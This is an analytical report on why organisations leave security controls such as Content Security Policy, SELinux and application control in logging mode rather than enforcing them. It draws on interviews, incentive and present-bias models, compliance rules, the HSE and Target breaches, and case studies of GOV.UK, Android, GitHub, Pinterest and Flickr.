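Ten of the 12 developers gave lack of time or money as a reason why sites have a weak policy or none. Half said that security is often a secondary goal while a team is building a website. By the time somebody asks for a CSP, the pages are full of code that a strict policy would block, and adding `'unsafe-inline'` takes much less work than rewriting them. Four developers said a policy is hard to maintain because new features keep needing new entries. Four complained of having to separate real problems from false positives in huge numbers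 of reports. One of them described a team whose faulty policy produced hundreds of errors per page and overwhelmed the team's own reporting server.

Five of the developers said they had deployed CSP to protect against injected scripts. Four cited a consultant's advice or a penetration test, in which a company pays someone to look for ways to break into its systems. A developer who adds a header to close an item in the tester's report has little reason to come back and tighten it.

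Roth describes another obstacle in Theobald (2021), *Too complex, too time-consuming, too expensive*, an article from the research centre where the study's authors worked. Different teams often manage a site's design and its content, so nobody has a complete list of its scripts. Outside suppliers may also have to rewrite their code, and they often have no interest in doing so.

Twelve people are too few for reliable percentages. Even if they had been a random sample, four out of 12 would be compatible with anything from about 10% to 65% of all such developers. The researchers recruited most of them through OWASP, a web security organisation, so the group probably cared more about security than most developers do. The interviews also focused on weak and abandoned policies, and the answers don't show how often a lack of time keeps a policy in report-only mode.

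Administrators of other controls make similar complaints. The technology writer Jack Wallen admits in *Why it's time to stop setting SELinux to Permissive or Disabled* (2021) that he did this himself "for the longest time", because SELinux kept stopping things from working and he had too many other tasks to keep troubleshooting it. On Red Hat's systems SELinux enforces from the start, so an administrator in this position has turned enforcement off to solve an urgent problem. There is no similar urgency to turn it back on, and doing so might bring the problem back.

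In a Microsoft forum post, *Is Windows Defender Application Control really practical to maintain compared to AppLocker?*, Adiya (2026) reported that application updates broke policies during testing and that maintaining the rules took a lot of time. Two people replied that the work becomes manageable once most rules approve publishers instead of individual files. One of them also sensibly advised leaving parts of the organisation in audit mode for longer, to learn from the logs before anything breaks, but did not say how much longer.

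### Who gets the blame

The disruption enforcement causes is easier to notice than the attacks it stops. If it blocks the payroll program, the payroll office notices within minutes, and it is easy to find out who changed the setting. If it blocks an attacker's program, work continues as usual. The control records the block, but the entry may look much like the others, and nobody can say what the program would have done.

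A manager can therefore have good personal reasons not to enforce a policy that would benefit the company. Suppose a company has 5,000 computers with an application control policy in audit mode. The following figures are invented:

- Each year there is a 2% chance of an attack that the policy would stop under enforcement. Such an attack would cost the company $5 million.
- Enforcement would block legitimate programs 2,000 times a year, at an average cost of $20.
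- There is a 25% chance each year that one of those blocks stops something as important as payroll, and that senior staff blame the manager who switched enforcement on. Call the damage to the manager's career 5 points.
- If the attack happens while the control is only logging, there is a 20% chance that anyone blames the manager for not enforcing. That would be much worse, at 100 points.

| Choice | Company's expected cost per year | Manager's expected damage per year |
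|---|---|---|
| Keep logging | 2% × $5 million = $100,000 | 2% × 20% × 100 = 0.4 points |
| Enforce | 2,000 × $20 = $40,000 | 25% × 5 = 1.25 points |

Enforcement would save the company an average of $60,000 a year but triple the expected damage to the manager. Although the manager fears the attack more than the payroll failure, they would be safer leaving the control unenforced, because the attack is unlikely and people would probably blame the attacker or the employee who opened the attachment.

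The result depends on how likely the company is to blame the manager for an attack. If that probability is above 62.5%, the manager would do better to enforce, since 2% × 62.5% × 100 is 1.25 points. A company could also make enforcement safer for the manager by having a director approve it and accept responsibility for the interruptions.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Three of the developers Roth and colleagues interviewed said that many companies care more about whether a website works than about its security. One said that a wrong policy easily breaks a site, for instance when a developer forgets a payment method that only one page uses. These remarks fit the example, but the researchers did not ask who had been blamed for what.

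### Why next week looks better every week

Postponement doesn't require a conflict of interest. A manager who would personally gain from enforcement may still put it off.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February, nearly everyone would choose 1 April. On 1 April, most people are inclined to wait, even though waiting means an extra hour of work. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards compared with all later ones.

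In the simplest version of their model, a person counts today's costs in full and multiplies all future costs by a number below 1. Suppose that switching a control to enforcement costs a manager 10 units of effort and trouble, that each week of delay costs 1 unit in added risk, and that the manager multiplies future costs by 0.8. On Monday morning the choices look like this:

```
switch today:           10
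switch in one week:     0.8 × (10 + 1) = 8.8
switch in two weeks:    0.8 × (10 + 2) = 9.6
switch in three weeks:  0.8 × (10 + 3) = 10.4
```

Next Monday looks best, so the manager decides to wait a week and sincerely intends to switch then. But next Monday the effort of switching is immediate again, so the same comparison leads the manager to wait another week. After a year, the manager has lost 52 units to the delay and still has the 10-unit job to do. Without the bias, the manager would have compared 10 units for switching now with 11 for switching a week later, and switched on the first Monday.

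This continues only if the manager believes every week that next week will be different. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person naive. A sophisticated person has the same bias but knows it. A sophisticated manager would accept a delay of one or two weeks but would not keep postponing the switch, because they would see that a delay of three weeks or more is worse than switching today (10.4 against 10).

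With the same bias, even a naive manager would switch at once if each week of delay did more than 2.5 units of harm, or if switching took less than 4 units of effort. Managers are therefore most likely to postpone the switch when the job is unpleasant and another week of waiting seems to do little harm, which describes many controls in logging mode.

*Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) extends the model to two-stage projects that bring no benefit until both stages are complete. A naive person tends never to start such a project if the first stage is the harder one. If the second stage is harder, they tend to start and never finish, which wastes the effort of starting. Report-only mode can resemble the second case, because an administrator can send the header in an afternoon, while enforcement may mean rewriting pages and arguing with the advertising department.

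According to the same paper, people who can choose how to divide the work also tend to make this worse. Suppose a job takes 12 hours and nobody can do more than 8 in a day. A naive person prefers to do 4 hours today and 8 tomorrow, the division most likely to leave the job unfinished. An administrator does something similar by approving the easy programs first and leaving every disputed one until just before enforcement.

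Logging differs from the two-stage model in that it has some value of its own. An administrator can use the log as an inventory or to investigate an incident. Each week of delay therefore seems less harmful, and the administrator has even less reason to turn enforcement on.

The model makes several assumptions that may not hold in an organisation:

- One person decides, does the work and bears the cost of delay. In a company, the added risk falls mostly on the organisation. A manager who doesn't feel it has no reason to switch this week or any other, with or without present bias.
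- The person knows the costs, and they stay the same. A real manager may be waiting for a supplier to fix a program, which would make enforcement cheaper later.
- Once the job is done, it is over. An enforced policy needs new entries for as long as the programs keep changing. If that upkeep cost 2 units a week and enforcement removed a risk worth only 1, never switching would be the right choice.

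An organisation's records could help distinguish procrastination from fear of blame. If a manager keeps postponing enforcement, the records should show a series of missed enforcement dates. A manager who fears blame would probably avoid setting a date.

### Tests on engineers and computer users

Software developers seem to discount the future heavily. In one experiment, 33 developers at two Greek companies had to choose between spending a week on a feature they would soon need and installing a library that had a 60% chance of saving work later. They stated how many days the library would have to save before they would choose it. Delaying the saving from one year to two cut its value to the typical developer by about 70%, while delaying it from four years to five cut its value by only about 40%. Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, repeated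 the experiment with professionals and students in other countries and again found discounting. The amount varied widely between people, and those with broader professional experience discounted less.

Present bias would produce a discount rate that falls over time. But these choices were hypothetical and about savings years away, so they don't show whether an engineer who plans to do something next Monday will do it.

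Other experiments study security decisions by people who are not administrators. *Update now or later?* put volunteers in a simulated workplace where they could install a security update immediately at a high cost, or wait for a free one and risk an attack in the meantime. In *A Promise Is A Promise*, Frik, Malkin and colleagues (2019) asked 300 people to imagine a message inviting them to turn on automatic updates. Some could only accept or ignore it, while others could also schedule the change for a week later.

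The added option to wait attracted some people who would otherwise have done nothing and some who would otherwise have acted immediately. Among people whose own computers did not update automatically, the share who said they would ignore the message fell from 90.9% to 79.2%. Among people who already used automatic updates and had to imagine that they didn't, the share who said they would turn them on at once fell from 71.4% to 54.8%. These answers were only intentions, and nobody had to act on them a week later.

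None of these experiments involved an administrator deciding whether to enforce a policy, and no study appears to have tested the model directly on that decision. There is evidence that security work runs late for many reasons besides procrastination. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) examined 132 delayed patching tasks from eight teams in two healthcare organisations and found causes in the technology, the people and the organisation. A similar study of controls in logging mode would be more useful than another experiment on hypothetical choices.

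### Rules that a logging control can satisfy

A manager might still enforce a policy if an auditor insisted on it. But many security rules require a control to be present, which is easier to check than whether it works. Roth and colleagues found that some online scanners check only that a site sends a CSP header, not whether an attacker could easily bypass the policy.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes widely used security checklists called benchmarks. Level 1 contains the basic settings, and Level 2 is for organisations that want more security. The Level 1 list for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, reproduced in Tenable's *CIS Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 v1.0.0 L1 Server* (2025), requires only that SELinux is not disabled. The full item, in Tenable's *1.3.1.4 Ensure the SELinux mode is not disabled*, lets the administrator choose enforcing or permissive mode, so a server can pass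 Level 1 while SELinux blocks nothing. However, permissive mode is not recommended there for production systems.

Level 2 requires SELinux to be in enforcing mode and the audit service to be running, according to Tenable's *CIS Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 v1.0.0 L2 Server* (2025). An organisation that follows only Level 1 could therefore leave SELinux permissive and switch off the audit service, which normally stores SELinux's messages.

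The US Defense Department is stricter. Its guide for the same operating system, quoted in STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must use a Linux Security Module configured to enforce limits* (2026), requires auditors to record a finding if SELinux is not in enforcing mode, or if its configuration file would start it in another mode. STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must enable the SELinux targeted policy* (2026) mentions permissive mode only as a temporary setting for developing or debugging on nonproduction systems. But auditors check the running mode with `getenforce`, which does not show permissive domains, so a server whose web server program is permissive could still pass.

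Businesses that take card payments have to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Since 31 March 2025, two of its requirements have covered scripts on payment pages:

- Requirement 6.4.3 tells a business to keep an inventory of these scripts, justify each one, and have a way to confirm that it is authorised and has not been altered.
- Requirement 11.6.1 calls for a mechanism "to alert personnel" to unauthorised changes to a payment page, in the wording that Akamai quotes. The standard's own examples include CSP violation reports, as a copy published by SECURITM shows.

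A report-only policy suits 11.6.1, which requires detection. It is less clear whether such a policy satisfies 6.4.3. Report URI's *PCI DSS 4.0.1 and Requirements 6.4.3 and 11.6.1* tells customers that it does, because the policy lists the authorised scripts and the browser reports any others. However, S4E's *Comprehensive Guide to PCI-DSS Client-Side Security* says 6.4.3 is meant to keep unauthorised code out of the page displayed in the customer's browser. A report-only policy lets that code run. Report URI sells CSP reporting, so it has an interest in the more lenient reading, but a business may well meet the inventory and authorisation rules without blocking anything.

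Small merchants can face a simpler test. Report URI's *Stripe CSP Attestation* explains that in January 2025 the council that runs the standard removed both requirements from the self-assessment questionnaire for businesses that leave card handling to another company, and added a new condition for using the questionnaire. The payment company Stripe now asks its merchants to tick a box to confirm that they have CSP. Report URI's *Stripe Now Asks You to Attest That You've Deployed a CSP* says that report-only mode counts. A merchant can also tick the box with a policy that nobody maintains, although the article warns that a policy written in March and then forgotten is no help with a script that a contractor adds in June.

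Requirement 6.4.2 of the same standard covers automated protection for public web applications. According to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.4.2*, a business may configure this protection to generate alerts instead of blocking attacks, but only if each alert is "immediately investigated". An organisation that chose alerts would need somebody available to investigate them, which could cost more than blocking.

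Australia's Essential Eight, a set of baseline security measures from the national cyber security agency, also includes application control, which requires organisations to let only approved programs run. On a plain reading, audit mode does not meet that requirement because it blocks nothing, though assessors may not apply the requirement that strictly.

Lenient rules probably do lead more organisations to install controls. DMARC records, for example, became more common after the large mail providers introduced their requirements. A rule that requires enforcement could also prompt administrators to ask for exemptions or avoid the control.

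### Permissive mode instead of nothing

Red Hat's *4.4. Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes* "strongly recommends" permissive mode to administrators who might otherwise disable SELinux permanently. Re-enabling SELinux later means waiting while the system relabels its files, which can take a long time and may cause significant downtime, as the CIS text warns. In permissive mode the system keeps labelling files and logging, so returning to enforcement should usually be easier.

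Permissive mode is a better choice than disabling SELinux, though neither setting blocks anything. But this advice also gives busy administrators an acceptable reason to stay in permissive mode, and Wallen warns readers against seeing it as a middle ground. Permissive mode may keep some administrators from disabling SELinux, and it may attract others who would have fixed the problem and gone on enforcing. The behaviour of the people who could schedule their updates for later suggests that both effects are real, but nobody seems to have counted the administrators in either group.

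### When logging is the right decision

Sometimes an organisation should not enforce its policy. The company with 5,000 computers would gain from enforcement because its policy would stop attacks with an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If attackers could easily get around the policy and it stopped only one such attack in ten, the benefit would fall to $10,000, while the interruptions would still cost $40,000. The company would do better to keep logging while it improved the policy, or to spend the money on something else. The same is true of a website whose only workable policy allows every inline script, since enforcing it would add little protection and might break a payment page.

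Enforcement may also endanger people. Suppose a hospital runs application control on the computers that display patients' vital signs. An unexpected block might hide an alarm for several minutes. The hospital could reasonably decide to log violations on those machines, restrict what can connect to them, and enforce the policy in its offices. Malware can also endanger patients, so the hospital has to weigh that risk against the risk of a block, which is much easier to test in advance.

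A manager who mainly fears blame has a strong incentive to say that enforcement would be too dangerous, and may believe it. To an outsider, this looks the same as the hospital's decision. The outsider can check by asking which programs failed when someone tried enforcement on a few spare machines. A hospital that has run this trial can name the programs and the harm their failure could do. If nobody has run one, the danger is still a guess, and the organisation can learn more by running a trial without putting a patient at risk.

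## What protection does a permanent log give?

A control that stays in logging mode can stop an attack only if somebody reads the log and steps in. This sometimes works. During a ransomware attack on Ireland's health service in 2021, two organisations acted on warnings and largely escaped. The health service's own antivirus software detected the attackers 44 days before the ransomware ran, but nobody stopped them. Logs also have other uses, which can be reason enough to keep one.

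### From a log entry to a prevented attack

Suppose an employee at the company with 5,000 computers opens an email attachment that contains an attacker's program. The application control policy doesn't allow the program, but it is in audit mode, so the program runs and Windows records a violation. That record prevents harm only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and acts before the attacker does any damage:

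```
chance of preventing the harm
    = chance that someone notices the entry in time
    × chance that they recognise the attack, if they notice the entry
    × chance that they stop it before the damage, if they recognise it
```

If these chances are 50%, 40% and 50%, the log prevents the harm 10% of the time. Hiring enough people to notice every entry would raise the figure only to 20%, because they would still misjudge most of the attacks they saw.

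An attack usually leaves more than one log entry, but the company's chances of acting on each entry are not independent. If nobody reads the log, nobody sees any of them, and a team that dismisses the first will probably dismiss the second. If ten entries each had an independent 10% chance of leading someone to stop the attack, the company would stop it about 65% of the time. With the same 10% chance per entry, this dependence would make the total lower.

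False positives make attacks harder to spot. In the earlier example, a large company logged about 33,000 legitimate violations a day. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take 34 people working full time. If the administrator approves the legitimate kinds already in the log, only about 13 legitimate entries a day will be of a new kind, and one person can check those. But approving those kinds is the same work the company would have to do before enforcement, so a company that stops correcting its policy also makes its log less useful as a warning.

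How long defenders have to act on a log entry depends on the attack. When the malicious review on shop.example copies a customer's card number, the attacker has the number before anyone at the shop can read the browser's report, so the report can only help the shop protect later customers. Ransomware attackers often spend days or weeks spreading through a network before encrypting files, which gives defenders more time.

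### The attack on Ireland's health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services and had more than 70,000 computers and other devices. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) is the review that its board commissioned from the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers after the attack.

On 18 March 2021, an HSE employee infected a computer by opening a malicious Excel file sent by email. On 31 March, the computer's antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use: Cobalt Strike, which lets an attacker control infected computers, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords. The software was in monitor mode, so it did not block them.

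Investigators found no significant activity by the attackers between 1 April and 6 May. If someone had followed up the alert in those five weeks, they might have ended the attack by dealing with a single computer.

The attackers became active again on 7 May and broke into the HSE's servers. The antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers that day, but the HSE had set it to monitor servers without blocking anything. By 12 May the attackers had also reached seven hospitals.

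The HSE then received several warnings from outside:

- On 12 May, its security supplier emailed about alerts on two servers and asked for a full scan. The HSE ran the scans the same day.
- That evening, a hospital that the review calls Hospital A reported that its network had been attacked, apparently from the HSE. The HSE investigated and wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source.
- On 13 May, the supplier warned of threats on at least 16 systems that nobody had dealt with since 7 May. The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers.

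At about 1 a.m. on 14 May, the attackers set off the ransomware, which encrypted files so that staff could not use them. The HSE shut down all its IT systems to contain the damage, and many health workers went back to pen and paper. HSE managers estimated that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of the IT environment. Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, reported that appointments fell by up to 80% in some areas and that the HSE's director general expected the recovery to cost more than $600 million. The attackers released a decryption key on 20 May, but the HSE took until August to decrypt all its servers, and 12 of its 1,087 applications were still not restored on 21 September.

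*Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, puts the HSE's detection time at 57 days, against an average of 207. The comparison makes the HSE look quicker than it was, because the 57 days ended when the attackers revealed themselves by setting off the ransomware. The antivirus software had detected their tools on day 13.

### Why nobody stopped it

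The HSE had problems at all three steps. Nobody monitored the antivirus alerts around the clock, and the HSE did not notice the 7 May alerts until its supplier pointed them out five days later. It is unclear what happened to the 31 March alert, because the ransomware encrypted the server that collected the alerts and the HSE could not find out which ones the server had received.

The HSE's staff also didn't understand how serious the alerts were. It had about 15 full-time-equivalent security staff, including two students, and most had a background in general IT. The HSE had no written plan for responding to a cyberattack. It had a contract with an outside firm for critical incidents but didn't call the firm in before the ransomware ran.

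The same attackers entered other organisations' networks, which makes it possible to compare responses:

| Organisation | What its software or supplier detected | What its staff did | Did the ransomware run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Attack tools, which the software did not block | Scanned and restarted servers | Yes |
| Hospital C | Cobalt Strike on two systems, which the software failed to quarantine | Asked its supplier, who said the risk was low | Yes |
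| Hospital A | Malware on several systems, which the software deleted | Called in specialists, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall | No |
| Department of Health | Signs of a possible attack | Called in specialists, who installed new security software | The new software blocked it on most systems |

PwC concludes that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded as Hospital A and the Department of Health did. Four organisations are too few to separate the effects of staff and software, but people at the two that escaped took the warning seriously and called for help.

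It is less certain that blocking the two tools on 31 March would have stopped the attack on the HSE. Hospital A's antivirus software deleted malware on 11 May, but the attackers were opening files there the next day. The attackers might likewise have tried other tools at the HSE. Blocking would at least have made the attack harder, and it would not have depended on someone reading the alert.

Most of the review's technical recommendations concern people and monitoring, such as appointing a head of cybersecurity, writing down how staff should handle alerts, continuing to pay an outside firm to watch for attacks, and setting up a central monitoring team with modern detection software. In their recommendations on the technical response and the management of cyber risks, the reviewers never explicitly tell the HSE to switch its antivirus software to blocking. However, they assessed the HSE against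 a list of controls that includes automatic removal of common malware by antivirus software.

The HSE case involved antivirus software, which is a default-allow control, rather than an allowlist. It is still relevant to logging mode because antivirus software in monitor mode also records actions it could have blocked. The HSE's alerts should have been easier to act on than an application control log, because an antivirus alert can name a known attack tool, while an audit event shows only that a program was not on the list. However, the case is a poor guide to how disruptive enforcing an allowlist would be, because an allowlist usually interrupts more legitimate work than antivirus software does.

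### Two days' warning at Target

Target, an American retail chain, had much less time to react in 2013. Attackers installed malware on its tills and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the attack from published reports.

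On 30 November, the attackers installed more malware to move the stolen data out of Target's network. A detection system from the security company FireEye raised an urgent alert, and it raised others when the attackers updated the malware a few days later. The attackers began moving the data out on 2 December. Target's security team didn't respond to the alerts and had not allowed the FireEye system to delete the malware automatically. The company learned of the theft from the US Justice Department on 12 December.

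The public evidence that automatic deletion was off is thin. The Senate staff relied on a Bloomberg Businessweek article instead of investigating this themselves. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, quotes a Reuters report that Bloomberg's sources were two people who had audited FireEye's role after the breach. They said Target's team had turned the function off before the attack.

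If so, Target was doing what most of FireEye's customers did. Two experts told Reuters that the vast majority turned off automatic deletion because it wrongly flagged legitimate data as malware and could halt email and web traffic. Administrators leave allowlists in logging mode for much the same reason.

Because Target had turned it off, the company depended on its staff to recognise the alerts. The Senate Commerce Committee staff note that one alert had only the generic name "malware.binary", and that employees might have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms. During a separate attack on Neiman Marcus, another retailer, staff dismissed almost 60,000 alerts as false positives, according to the DataBreaches.net post.

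The Senate staff also suggest that Target could have used two default-deny allowlists, one for programs on its machines and one for outside servers to which its network could upload files. If enforced, the second could have stopped the attackers from sending data to their server in Russia. In logging mode, it would have produced another alert for the team that had missed the earlier ones.

### Reasons to keep a log permanently

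Even if a log stops few attacks, it can help investigators afterwards. The HSE did not collect its system and network logs in one place, so investigators had to install their own software to find out what the attackers had done. The investigators could not establish conclusively whether the attackers had taken copies of the data they could reach, although some of it later appeared online. Better logs might have helped the HSE decide which patients to warn. The loss of the HSE's antivirus server shows that an organisation also has to store its logs where attackers can't destroy them.

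A log can also reveal software that the organisation didn't know it had. The HSE had no complete list of its applications and spent a lot of time compiling one during the recovery. An application control policy in audit mode could have shown which unlisted programs ran on each computer. It would not have shown which hospital services depended on them, so staff would still have had to find that out.

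Logging mode can also prepare an organisation for an emergency. If the administrator keeps the policy up to date, the organisation could enforce it within hours of a serious warning and accept more false positives than usual for a few days. The HSE shut down everything, which was probably far more disruptive than blocking unlisted programs would have been. But this plan works only if somebody recognises the attack early, and the organisation should test enforcement on a few computers beforehand.

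Some services use report-only mode solely for monitoring. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for their owners, uses report-only CSP headers to find which scripts run on its customers' pages. It can then alert a customer to a new or malicious script. The customer gets an inventory of scripts without first writing a strict policy, and Cloudflare's software analyzes much of the report data.

In each of these uses, someone has a reason to read the log. An organisation that has deliberately chosen permanent monitoring should be able to name the person who reads the entries and say how quickly they must respond. If it can't, the log may still help investigators after an attack, but the organisation shouldn't expect it to prevent one.

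### When a log is mistaken for protection

A permanent log can do harm if people believe the control is blocking attacks. Suppose a company's security dashboard shows application control on all 5,000 computers, but 4,500 of them are in audit mode. A director who sees "100% covered" may decide not to pay for other defences. The dashboard would be more useful if it counted the 500 enforcing computers separately.

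Similarly, on 10 May 2021, staff at Hospital C asked their security supplier whether they should worry about the Cobalt Strike alerts. The supplier said the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. According to PwC, the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files. The hospital did not investigate further, and the ransomware ran there four days later.

The evidence from the HSE is mixed. The reviewers say the organisation relied too heavily on its antivirus software to detect and prevent threats, even though it blocked nothing on the servers. But the HSE's managers did not think they were safe. They had rated a serious cyber incident as likely in their risk register, and a presentation to the board in November 2020 had listed many known weaknesses.

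Audits can also give false assurance. An assessor certified Target as compliant with the card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before the attackers entered its network. Target's case shows that a company can pass an audit and still be unable to act on its own alerts. The certificate covered much more than the FireEye setting, so it isn't evidence that the assessor mistook logging for blocking.

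These cases don't show how common false assurance is. Researchers could measure this by asking managers which controls would block an unapproved program, then running a harmless one to see whether it is blocked. If the program ran, they could also time how long staff took to notice the log entry, identify the program and disconnect the computer. The HSE's reviewers recommended a larger exercise of this kind, in which ethical hackers would simulate a complete ransomware attack.

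A company could use such drills to replace the invented percentages in the earlier example with its own. If its staff stopped two of 20 simulated attacks in time, the best estimate of their success rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Even at 32%, staff would fail to stop about two-thirds of attacks in time.

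## What has moved controls from logging to enforcement?

Google took about 16 months to move Android phones from logging SELinux violations to enforcing a policy on every process. GOV.UK, the British government's website, took more than eight years to get from its first report-only header to enforcement. In most of the quicker cases, someone had chosen a date or a software release for enforcement in advance.

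| Control | Logging | Enforcement | What ended the logging stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK, CSP | From 2015, at first only in a preview environment | Summer 2023 | A decision by the site's team |
| Android, SELinux | From July 2013 | Four domains in October 2013, all domains in late 2014 | Google's releases and its rules for manufacturers |
| Fedora Linux, new SELinux domains | For one release | In the next release | The release timetable |
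| Windows networks, sign-in with certificates | From May 2022 | February 2025 | A Microsoft update, after two postponements |
| Windows networks, LDAP signing | Since before 2019 | By default only in new installations of Windows Server 2025 | A new product version |
| US federal agencies, DMARC | Due by January 2018 | Due by October 2018 | A government order |

Nobody assigned these methods at random, and organisations that succeed are more likely to publish an account than those that give up. The cases show that each method can work and how people carried it out, but they are weak evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

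### GOV.UK, one application at a time

*Experimenting with Content Security Policy on GOV.UK* (2015) describes a trial that one of the site's developers ran in February 2015, when the team had paused its planned work to make repairs and experiment. The developer wrote a small program to collect violation reports and put a report-only header on the homepage in the preview environment, where the team tried out changes.

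The policy had to allow every inline script because GOV.UK's pages contained a short one that the team wanted to keep for speed, and most browsers could not yet allow an individual script by its hash. A test version of Firefox ran the approved script but logged it as blocked.

GOV.UK later set out its decision to adopt CSP in a public document, RFC 98, which Report URI summarises in *GOV.UK ran CSP in report-only for years*. The developers wanted an extra defence against cross-site scripting after an incident in one of their own applications. They also wanted some protection in case anyone tampered with the stored text that GOV.UK uses to build its pages.

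The developers chose to add the policy to each of the about 15 applications that produce those pages, rather than once in the delivery network in front of them all. They gave up "consistency across GOV.UK, and completeness" in exchange for "safety and incremental ...". This also let them see the policy's effects while working on their own computers.

Suppose a team has 15 applications, and enforcement has an independent 10% chance of breaking something important in each. If the team enforces everywhere on the same day, the chance of at least one serious fault is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, and there may be several to repair at once. If it enforces one application at a time, each fault affects only that application, which the team can return to report-only mode during the repair. The expected number of faults is 1.5 either way, unless the team learns from the early ones.

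GOV.UK developers can test a Content Security Policy in report-only mode, then enforce the same text by removing one setting. The applications share a base policy, and each can add to it. According to *Module: GovukContentSecurityPolicy*, the documentation for the shared code, an application uses report-only mode if its settings contain a variable called `GOVUK_CSP_REPORT_ONLY` and otherwise enforces the policy.

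The applications that serve the public site began enforcing their Content Security Policy in summer 2023, "following a number of years running in report-only mode", according to *Content Security Policy on GOV.UK*. The team left out Whitehall, an application whose public pages it was already working to retire. This was sensible because it saved the team from cleaning up pages that would soon be gone and kept one difficult application from delaying the others. The team had not yet extended the policy to the applications that editors use, but hoped to eventually.

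The team did not wait for violation reports to stop before enforcing the policy. It stored the reports for 30 days and filtered out those from the browser extensions that caused the most. Because there were so many false positives, it expected to remove reporting altogether once it was enforcing, but the live policy that Report URI reproduces still includes the reporting address.

Neither account explains why enforcement began in 2023. Report URI says the years of logging were deliberately spent finding and fixing problems, but it sells CSP reporting and so has an interest in describing them that way. GOV.UK's manual gives only the approximate length of the period, which may include long stretches when nobody worked on the policy. The two accounts also don't name anyone responsible for getting to enforcement, so GOV.UK is weak evidence for the common advice to appoint such a person.

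One benefit of waiting was a stronger policy. The team's first policy was weak because GOV.UK had to allow all inline scripts in 2015. The live policy uses a nonce for scripts, so this is no longer necessary.

### Websites that kept improving their policies

Roth and colleagues found three main examples of lasting success with CSP among 10,000 popular websites. The three sites, GitHub, Pinterest and Flickr, each took a different route.

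GitHub shortened its allowlist by changing the site. In November 2013 its policy, which never used `'unsafe-inline'`, allowed scripts from five sources, including Google Analytics and the company that delivered GitHub's files. A year later GitHub stopped using Google Analytics and moved its files to two of its own addresses. It then moved all its scripts to one of them, which remained the only script source the policy allowed until the study ended in December 2018.

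Pinterest began with a weaker policy and tightened it. After five months of testing, it enforced an allowlist of 15 sites in July 2014 but still allowed inline scripts. The list had grown to 23 sites by May 2017, when Pinterest added nonces and `'strict-dynamic'`. Modern browsers then ignored both the list and `'unsafe-inline'`, the setting that had allowed inline scripts. The list kept growing because older browsers still relied on it.

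In October 2015, Flickr also enforced a policy that allowed inline scripts. It tested nonces in report-only mode from May 2017 and enforced them in July, but had to switch between report-only mode and enforcement three times before they stayed enforced from August. In March 2018 it began testing `'strict-dynamic'`, which was still in report-only mode at the end of the year.

Pinterest and Flickr each enforced an acceptable policy, then used report-only mode for the next improvement. This is a better use of the mode than delaying all enforcement until the strictest policy is ready, provided the improvements follow, though Pinterest's most important one took almost three years.

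Roth and colleagues caution that these are major companies that can spend a lot of time and money on their policies. By December 2018, 79 sites had dropped CSP after using it in either mode for at least a year.

In the same study, 63 sites stopped restricting content after enforcing CSP for at least a month. The researchers found violations on 15 of them, and code from other companies caused violations on nine of those. On 25 of the other 48 sites, the policy listed a growing number of outside companies. This fits GitHub's experience, since GitHub removed most of its outside dependencies. But a site that depends on advertising could not easily do the same, so GitHub's method might not work there.

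### Android's path from permissive to enforcing

Stephen Smalley of the US National Security Agency, which first released SELinux in 2000, worked on bringing it to Android. His *Security Enhancements (SE) for Android* (2014) describes, with dates, Android's move from logging to enforcement.

Android 4.3, released in July 2013, included SELinux in permissive mode. Its policy also treated every domain as "unconfined", allowing them nearly everything, so the logs could not have recorded much of what a strict policy would break.

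Android 4.4 followed on 31 October 2013 and enforced the policy on four domains: `installd`, which installs apps; `netd`, which manages the network; `vold`, which manages storage; and `zygote`, which starts app processes. The last three run with full administrative rights and `installd` has some of those rights, so an attacker who took over any of the four could do serious damage. Apps remained permissive, and Android logged their violations.

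Google also wrote this division into its requirements for manufacturers. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 4.4 Compatibility Definition* required manufacturers to enforce the same domains on their devices that Google enforced. Domains for other companies' apps were supposed to stay permissive so that the apps would keep working.

The next version removed that exception. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 5.0 Compatibility Definition* includes in its list of changes that no permissive domains are allowed. By the project's count, Google had gone from no enforcement to enforcement on more than 60 domains.

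Samsung moved faster on its own phones. It shipped the Galaxy S4 with SELinux in permissive mode in April 2013 and switched the phone to enforcing with an update that October. By early 2014, Samsung had no permissive domains and only two unconfined ones. A faster approach than Google's was therefore workable, although Google had to consider the devices of many manufacturers.

### How Google dealt with unfinished policies

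Google still had domains whose policies were not ready. Its developers handled them with a policy instruction called `permissive_or_unconfined`, which has different effects in different versions of the system:

- In versions for developers, the unfinished domain is permissive, so SELinux logs everything that the policy does not yet allow.
- In the version on phones for sale, the domain is enforcing but unconfined, so SELinux applies a policy that allows most things.

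Google could thus truthfully say that every domain on a customer's phone was enforcing, even if the policy for some of them blocked very little. This resembles a website that enforces CSP with `'unsafe-inline'`. Google, however, kept tightening the policy. Smalley (2014), in *Protecting the Android TCB with SELinux*, counted how many domains on a Nexus 5 phone were properly confined:

| Version | Confined domains | All domains |
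|---|---|---|
| Android 4.4 | 4 | 47 |
| Preview of the next release | 49 | 61 |
| Development code later in 2014 | 62 | 65 |

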